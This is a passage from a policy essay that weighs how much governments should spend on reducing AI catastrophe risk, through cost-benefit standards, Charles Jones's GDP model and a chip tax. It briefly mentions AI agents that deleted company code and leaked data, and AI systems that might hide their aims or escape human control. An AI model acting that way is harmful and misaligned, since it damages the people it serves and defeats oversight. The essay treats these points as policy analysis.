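Researchers could investigate some of the parts, such as how often developers adopt published safety methods and how often earlier grants produced a method worth adopting. There is less evidence about the others. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, start from the premise that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophe "remains uncertain". They questioned 24 American experts to find the most promising measures, using a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements over several rounds. A panel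 like this can help a government choose between measures, but it cannot establish that one of them reduces the risk by a few thousandths of a percentage point.

The spending could also increase the risk, since some alignment research makes AI more capable. If a programme prevented a catastrophe in three of every 100,000 possible futures but caused one in two others, it would reduce the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, which is below the break-even. An advocate who argues that any serious effort must have some chance of helping also has to account for its chance of doing harm.

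A government that insisted on proof of effectiveness would have to stop funding much besides AI safety. Nobody has measured how much a submarine patrol or an embassy reduces the chance of war. Governments fund them on expert judgement, which they revise as they learn more. For AI safety, the lack of measurement seems a good reason to start with less than $10 billion, fund the most promising work first and stop funding approaches that fail.

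A gradual start would also suit the size of the field. Spread over ten years, $10 billion is $1 billion a year, a hundred times the regular budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Shulman and Thornley put total spending on reducing the risk of AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, though that estimate is now old. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, including computing, $1 billion would pay for 2,500. Recruiting that many good researchers would take years, and the last projects funded would probably be much worse than the first.

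### Damage short of catastrophe

A disaster that killed a million people would not count in the five steps, because the threshold is 5 billion deaths. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that smaller AI accidents may become a permanent part of economic life. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive data. Jackson, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. Even if no single accident came close to a national catastrophe, their total cost could become very large, perhaps large enough to cancel out the benefits of adopting AI.

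Public spending could also pay for itself by preventing some of the damage from AI accidents and AI-assisted attacks. If that damage costs Americans $50 billion a year, a $1 billion annual programme would break even by preventing 2% of it. Officials could check the programme's progress against insurance claims and incident reports. The argument would persuade people who think talk of extinction is fanciful.

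But the money would then have to fund work that prevents ordinary accidents, such as better monitoring of agents and faster recovery from failures. Research on controlling systems far more intelligent than people might do little for a company whose agent deletes its database next week. Companies also have more reason to pay to prevent losses they would bear themselves. *Machine Learning*, from the Washington think tank New Lines Institute (2026), proposes spending with this more ordinary aim. It calls for $1.5 billion of federal research over five years on combining machine learning with explicit logical rules, on the grounds that present systems are too unreliable for the most sensitive uses. A fair test of that proposal would count failures in hospitals or aircraft, without needing an estimate of the chance that AI kills billions of people.

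Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about pandemics. One estimate is that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year, and reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year, so they could pay for themselves even if nobody ever engineers a pathogen that could kill billions. AI safety has no comparable record of past disasters, so the case for publicly funding it is less secure than the case for pandemic preparedness, at least for now.

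### Hospitals, roads and mosquito nets

Health services often judge a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (one year of life in full health). American researchers frequently cite a limit of $50,000. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure has no particular moral significance and has not kept up with prices and incomes since the mid-1990s. Updating it would give more than $100,000. At $100,000 per year of life, the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, just enough to justify a $400 billion package. At $50,000, it is worth half as much, too little to justify the whole package, though they believe many of its parts would still be justified.

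They make the same complaint about the limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, long used. But that limit may be too high. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gained an extra year of healthy life for each additional £13,000 or so it spent. If the money for AI safety would otherwise go to the health service, it has to gain a year of healthy life for less than that, however much people would be willing to pay to avoid a risk.

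The package compares even less favourably with the cheapest ways of saving lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that saving a life with mosquito nets in poor countries costs roughly $5,000. At that price, $10 billion would save 2 million people, although the cost per life would rise long before spending on nets reached that amount.

| Standard that $10 billion of AI safety spending has to meet | Necessary fall in the risk of global catastrophe, percentage points |
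|---|---|
| $11.8 million per statistical life, discounted at 3% | 0.0006 |
| $7 million per statistical life, discounted at 7% | 0.0015 |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, discounted at 7% | 0.0024 |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life, discounted at 7% | 0.005 |
| £13,000 per year of healthy life, discounted at 7% | 0.014 |
| $5,000 per life, counting lives worldwide, discounted at 7% | 0.08 |

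The hardest standard in the table is more than a hundred times as demanding as the easiest. AI safety spending that cut the risk by 0.003 points would be a good investment by the Transportation Department's standard, but a poor one by the standard of a hospital with a long waiting list. A government that uses only the Transportation Department's standard will approve many programmes that are worth their cost, but it won't find out whether it could save more people some other way.

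Road safety is the fairest comparison, since the department responsible for it also sets the value of a statistical life used here. About 41,000 Americans a year die on the roads. At $7 million a life, a $10 billion road programme that worked at once would break even by preventing about 1,400 deaths, or a third of one per cent of road deaths over the decade. Engineers can count crashes before and after they rebuild a junction, so they would soon know whether the programme was on course. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American is about ten times as likely to die in a global catastrophe this decade as in a car accident. If that is even roughly right, it's odd for a government to spend heavily on road safety and almost nothing on preventing global catastrophes.

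### From a good return to an obligation

American law uses cost-benefit analysis mainly to restrain agencies. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered agencies to show that the benefits of major regulations justify their costs. Courts have struck down rules when agencies gave too little weight to the results, and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose costs that significantly exceed the benefits. None of this requires Congress to fund a programme merely because it passes a cost-benefit test.

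However, if a government will spend $7 million to prevent one expected death on the road, moral consistency seems to require it to explain why it won't spend $1 million to prevent one expected death from AI. The same citizens face both risks, and their deaths would be equally bad. An official could have a good reason to refuse, such as doubt that the AI programme would work or a better use for the money, but refusing to consider the matter would be harder to defend.

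This argument supports a duty to appraise AI safety spending as carefully as other spending to protect people's lives, and to give reasons for the result. It doesn't establish a duty to spend $10 billion, since the government also leaves many worthwhile road schemes unbuilt. The economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums with a different model, but showing that a larger sum is worthwhile wouldn't establish a duty to spend it either.

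### Certain needs and speculative ones

Even if the expected benefits were equal, many people would rather spend the money on those who need help now. A patient who will die without dialysis has a strong complaint against a government that refuses to pay for it. If the government cancels AI safety research, each person can complain of losing only a tiny chance of survival, about 1 in 116,000 at the break-even point. Some philosophers think a government should compare people's complaints one at a time and answer the strongest first, however many weaker ones there are. The patient's benefit is also nearly certain, whereas the research may achieve nothing.

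A government that applied this reasoning strictly would stop funding vaccines, food inspection and road safety, because each reduces any one person's risk only slightly. The people a guard rail saves are as real as the dialysis patient, even though nobody will ever learn their names. A government that always responded to the strongest present complaint would prevent very little harm, and would face more such complaints every year.

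The remaining part of the objection is that an unknown risk differs from a small one. Officials know roughly how many deaths a guard rail prevents, but they are guessing at the effect of alignment research. When the estimates are equal, it is reasonable to prefer the guard rail, partly because enthusiasts' guesses tend to be optimistic. This justifies discounting uncertain benefits, but a large enough benefit would still justify the spending after a heavy discount. If officials divided the estimated effect of an AI safety programme by ten to allow for optimism, a claimed reduction of 0.02 points would still exceed the break-even figure.

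Governments can also choose measures that help in either case. Fist and colleagues, writing about the danger that AI will automate AI research, recommend only policies that cost little or that bring clear benefits even if the danger turns out to be unlikely. For example, they propose technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker is an AI system or a criminal gang. The drawback is that this rule favours familiar kinds of protection. It could exclude research on whether an AI system is hiding its aims, because that research may be useless if no system ever does so, even though it may be indispensable if one does.

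### Future generations and the consent of voters

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with how humanity's distant future goes, have a much more powerful argument for spending. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent the births of an enormous number of people who might have lived happily. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not base their policy on this second loss, because the argument justifies far too much.

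If a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 1,000 lives in expectation. A government that valued each of those lives at $7 million, without discounting, would value that reduction at $7 billion. It could then justify paying scientists large salaries to abandon slightly risky fields, or building underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for these measures. Most voters care much less about whether future generations exist, so they would soon vote the government out. Shulman and Thornley add that imposing such a policy against citizens' wishes would be open to clear moral objections, even if a government could do so.

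They also think leaving the argument out would lose little, because the best measures for the distant future already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure achieves less. In one of their examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

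A critic can answer that voters' unwillingness to pay shows what a government can do without losing their support, but not what it owes. A parliament elected only by men would have been wrong to value women's interests at whatever men were willing to pay for them. People not yet born cannot vote either, as the judges in the Swiss climate case pointed out.

The analogy with women's votes is imperfect, because the women existed and had interests that the law ignored, whereas philosophers disagree about whether merely possible people can have any claim to be born. But the critic does not need to settle that disagreement, because many people will be born after a catastrophe that falls short of extinction, and they will have to live with the damage. A government can give weight to their interests without treating the absence of a trillion others as an overwhelming loss. It can also limit the burden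 on people alive today, for instance by capping such spending at a fixed share of the budget, which would avoid the underground colonies.

Shulman and Thornley leave room for concern about the future, provided that citizens share it. They would count what people are willing to pay for moral reasons, as the US Justice Department once counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. They want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens and then accept the result, partly because people who feared that longtermists would impose heavy sacrifices might refuse to work with them.

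Public attitudes seem open to persuasion. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is today. However, someone who agrees that extinction is uniquely bad might still vote against a tax to prevent it. Answers that shift this much with the wording are also an unreliable basis for setting a budget.

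Willingness to pay is a weak form of consent. The official value of a statistical life comes mostly from wages, and a roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work has not said how much AI risk the country should tolerate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that governments have not agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI, and argues that the acceptable level of harm to human life should be decided through democratic deliberation. Legislators could use the $7 million figure as evidence in that debate, but they would still have to defend their chosen level of protection to the people who live with it.

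## How much a society should spend: Charles Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley asked whether a fixed list of measures was worth the money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large the budget should be. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concluded that the United States should probably spend at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

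### Consumption now against survival later

Everyone in the model is alike, so one person can represent the whole country. This person divides income between ordinary consumption and spending that lowers the chance of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and anyone who survives it lives out the rest of a normal life.

Let y be income, c consumption and x spending on safety, so that c + x = y. The satisfaction from consumption is u(c), the chance of extinction is δ(x), and the satisfaction from the rest of life is V, which β discounts because it comes later. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

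u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

An extra dollar for safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction that the last dollar of consumption would have brought. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) × βV. The person should keep spending until the cost of another dollar equals the gain:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Let s be the share of income that goes to safety, so that x/c equals s/(1 − s). Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives the rule:

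s/(1 − s) = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) × c)]

The right-hand side is the product of the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of remaining life relative to yearly consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum, which means that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so remaining life is worth about 180 times yearly consumption. With a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

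### The baseline and the simulations

That example treats effectiveness as fixed, although it changes with the amount spent. In the full model, Jones assumed that the risk of extinction is 1% without any spending and that no budget could bring it below 0.5%. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. He also assumed that the danger arrives after ten years, which determines how long people can spend money on reducing it and how many years of life they would lose to extinction.

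| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
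| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget, because it takes less money to remove most of the risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, such as an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

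These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best amount was zero in only 12.8% of the simulations. The average is also not a recommendation, because a government that doesn't know whether the right amount is zero or 16% shouldn't necessarily spend 8%.

### When the best amount is zero

In Jones's model, a society should spend something if the first dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Removing that half is worth 60% of a year's GDP, because the value of remaining life ten years from now is 120 years of consumption. Jones multiplies the 60% by the effectiveness of the spending, which is 0.5 for one year's GDP and therefore about 5 for ten years' GDP. The first dollar therefore brings about $3 of benefit.

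If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar brings only 30 cents of benefit. Later dollars bring even less, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective, because the first dollar then brings 60 cents of benefit.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, but it removes only two-thirds of a risk whose complete removal is worth 60% of one year's GDP. At the paper's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, each American would give up about $134,000 to reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

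The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when working out how far the risk falls, but sets the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of cost cuts the return on the first dollar from $3 to 30 cents, the same effect as lowering the risk to 0.1%. The best amount to spend is then zero at the baseline, and would also be zero in most of the 10 million simulations. The version of the paper in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press) keeps the original conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified.

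With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, some spending is still worthwhile under the corrected model once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. If the risk is 5%, the corrected model gives 8.3% of GDP a year, the same share that the original gives for a 0.5% risk. The correction also does not affect the simpler calculation in the paper's introduction. People who value their lives at $10 million would pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk of death, equivalent to a little over 5% of income a year for 20 years. But that calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

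### How likely extinction is

The correction makes the estimate of risk more important, because the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 1% and very large if it is 5%. The 5% figure comes from a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. That difference alone would change the best budget by several per cent of GDP.

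The survey covered risk over the long run or the next century, but the model uses the risk over about a decade. Like Ord's estimate, the survey also included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Both differences suggest that 5% is too high for the model. On the other hand, the researchers presumably expected some safety work, while the model uses the risk without any, so 5% could also be too low.

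Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised further doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), noting that people tend to overstate very small probabilities and to give more weight to dangers they can easily picture. He also quotes critics of the survey, one of whom complains that it was funded, worded and analysed by people already worried about extinction. Their involvement is a reason to want estimates from people with less of a stake in the result, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

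Other estimates are even further apart. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month surge in its abilities. That number is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk have no empirical support and distract from surveillance and concentrated corporate power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that research like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

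Lashkari asks whether a government should average such estimates or prepare for the worst plausible case. Preparing for the worst seems to favour spending only if the uncertainty is about how great the danger is. If the worst plausible case is a large danger that research does nothing to reduce, a cautious government would do better to restrict AI than to fund research.

### The first million and the hundredth billion

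The model's weakest input is how far spending lowers the risk. No data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and Lashkari put two question marks beside the 0.01 in the simpler example. Gan confirms that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

A government couldn't put off estimating how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises both to limit the danger of losing control of AI and to delay AI by no more than a year. The most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months of all the developer's computing power, the research takes about 17 months, which is within the 30 months the regulator has allowed. If the research were only half as productive, it would take 34 months,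 and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

On Jones's curve, early and late spending are also almost equally effective. Effectiveness per dollar falls by half only after a society has spent a whole year's GDP on safety, so a dollar in the hundredth billion reduces the risk 99.8% as much as a dollar in the first million. Returns fall much faster in real research programmes. The first million might pay for a test that developers lack and would use next month. By the hundredth billion, a government would have funded every promising proposal and most of the mediocre ones.

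The following example uses invented reductions in risk, and values each life saved among 330 million Americans at $10 million.

| Spending | Fall in the risk of extinction, percentage points | Benefit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0.005 | 165 |
| Next $9 billion | 0.005 | 165 |
| Next $90 billion | 0.001 | 33 |

Spending the full $100 billion brings $363 billion in benefits, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test. But the last $90 billion costs nearly three times as much as the benefits it adds, so the government should stop at or soon after $10 billion. The average return alone therefore cannot justify a large budget. Jones's curve may well understate the effect of the first billion and overstate that of the hundredth.

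One limit on spending is the supply of researchers. At $400,000 each, 1% of US GDP would pay for about 825,000 of them, compared with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred full-time outside testers. Until universities had trained more people, much of the extra money would go on higher salaries for those already in the field. Lashkari notes that the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, so a country can devote that much to a long-term danger. But much climate spending goes on equipment such as wind turbines, which, unlike good research ideas, can be made in large numbers in factories.

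DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, points out that Jones does not explain how to spend so much. It suggests salaries for leading computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties, and a great deal of computing power. Computing could absorb far more money than salaries. If AI systems can do much of the safety research, a government could expand it by buying chips, without waiting for universities to train more researchers. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. People would still have to decide which questions to study and whether to trust the answers, so buying chips would raise the limit on useful spending but not remove it.

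### One per cent of GDP and the testing centre

FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* put US GDP at $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Adding the growth reported in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and its earlier releases brings the figure to about $33 trillion. One per cent of GDP is therefore about $330 billion a year, which is more than private investors put into American AI in 2025 and 33,000 times the $10 million that Congress gives the Commerce Department's testing centre.

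Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on an online forum, draws a strong conclusion from a similar gap. World spending on AI safety was just over $100 million in 2024, so the post concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.)

The gap does not prove this. The larger figure comes from the model, so it depends on an unmeasured curve and on arithmetic that seems to be wrong. It also covers everything a society does to reduce the danger, including companies' own safety work and any growth lost by slowing AI down, whereas the testing centre does only a small part of that work. In a talk in August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify". That is still 10,000 times the centre's budget, and nobody has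 shown what a testing centre would do with that much money.

The gap does suggest that Congress did not set the centre's budget by weighing the danger, and a much smaller calculation shows that it should. Another $10 million a year for a decade would cost $100 million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the increase would be worth its cost if it saved ten American lives in expectation, which means cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 33 million. Nobody can measure a change that small either. But officials can name things the money would buy, such as enough staff to test a model before its release, and one such test could plausibly reduce the risk by that much. Small increases are therefore much easier to defend than spending 1% of GDP.

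### Companies that put other people at risk

Even a correct model with perfect data would show only what a society would gain by spending, not that its government has a duty to spend. The average person in Jones's model both faces the danger and pays to reduce it, so nobody wrongs anybody else.

In reality, a few companies create much of the risk and everyone bears it. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. That would be worth $3.3 billion to 330 million Americans. A developer that considered only the danger to its own 10,000 employees would value the precaution at $100,000, so it would refuse to pay $1 million for it, even though the benefit to everyone else is thousands of times that price. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities, and Jones thinks those from AI companies are huge.

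Competition makes this worse. In Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company expects its rivals to race ahead whatever it does, and may believe it is more careful than they are, so it races too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. If the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect that succeeding would leave them worse off.

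Externalities can supply the missing step. If a company exposes people to a risk of death for its own profit and without their consent, they have a complaint against it. They cannot inspect its models or shut down its data centres, because the law reserves that kind of force for the state. If a government forbids people to protect themselves and then lets the company carry on, it shares responsibility for the danger.

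A company could reply that people would accept the risk if they understood the benefits. Some of Jones's earlier work supports this. In the August talk, Jones described a model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who value a given percentage rise in income equally, however rich they already are, would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% at most. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even very cautious people would accept about 25%, because dying of cancer is no better than being killed by an AI system.

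This reply has some force for a patient whom AI might cure, but less for a healthy 20-year-old. No one has asked either of them, and a model of what people would accept is a poor substitute for their consent, particularly when the company relying on the model benefits from the result. A legislature should make this choice, and it can also require precautions that lower the risk without giving up the cures.

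It follows that the government's duty is mainly to control the companies. It could do this by restricting dangerous models or making developers pay for precautions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could reduce the risk in some markets. Public spending is necessary where the government needs inspectors, or where research would reduce a danger that rules cannot.

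### A tax on AI chips

Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research. Like a levy on developers to pay for audits, the tax would charge the companies that create the risk, and it would also discourage them from adding to it.

If buyers spent $400 billion a year on these chips, a 5% tax would raise $20 billion, assuming sales did not fall. That is about 2,000 times the testing centre's yearly budget. To raise 1% of GDP, the rate would have to be above 80%, and far fewer companies would buy chips in the United States.

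The tax would be easy to collect because there are few chip makers and governments can track large shipments. But it would be poorly targeted, since a hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay as much per chip as a developer training the most dangerous model, and a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one. The government could exempt universities and hospitals. It could also tax only the computing used to train models, since cloud companies can tell training from everyday use, according to research cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan warns that it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so a discount for safety work would invite false claims. A fee based on each model's danger would be fairer, but it would require measuring that danger first.

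Gan also considers making developers shift computing power to safety without passing money through the Treasury. In the scenario with a 75% risk, moving some of the computing power that serves customers into safety research early on cuts the risk to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of their AI services during the surge. Taking the computing power from the development of stronger models sometimes sacrifices less value, depending on how much customers would gain from getting those models sooner. A tax on every chip falls on both uses regardless of this difference. But requiring developers to shift computing power produces research inside the companies, which they may not publish, whereas a tax can pay for independent work.

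The tax and the research budget in Jones's proposal also don't have to be equal, because the right tax depends on how much harm the companies might do and the right research budget depends on how much good the research can achieve. If the right tax raised $20 billion a year and safety researchers could use only $5 billion well, the government should still collect the full $20 billion, and could spend the other $15 billion on hospitals.
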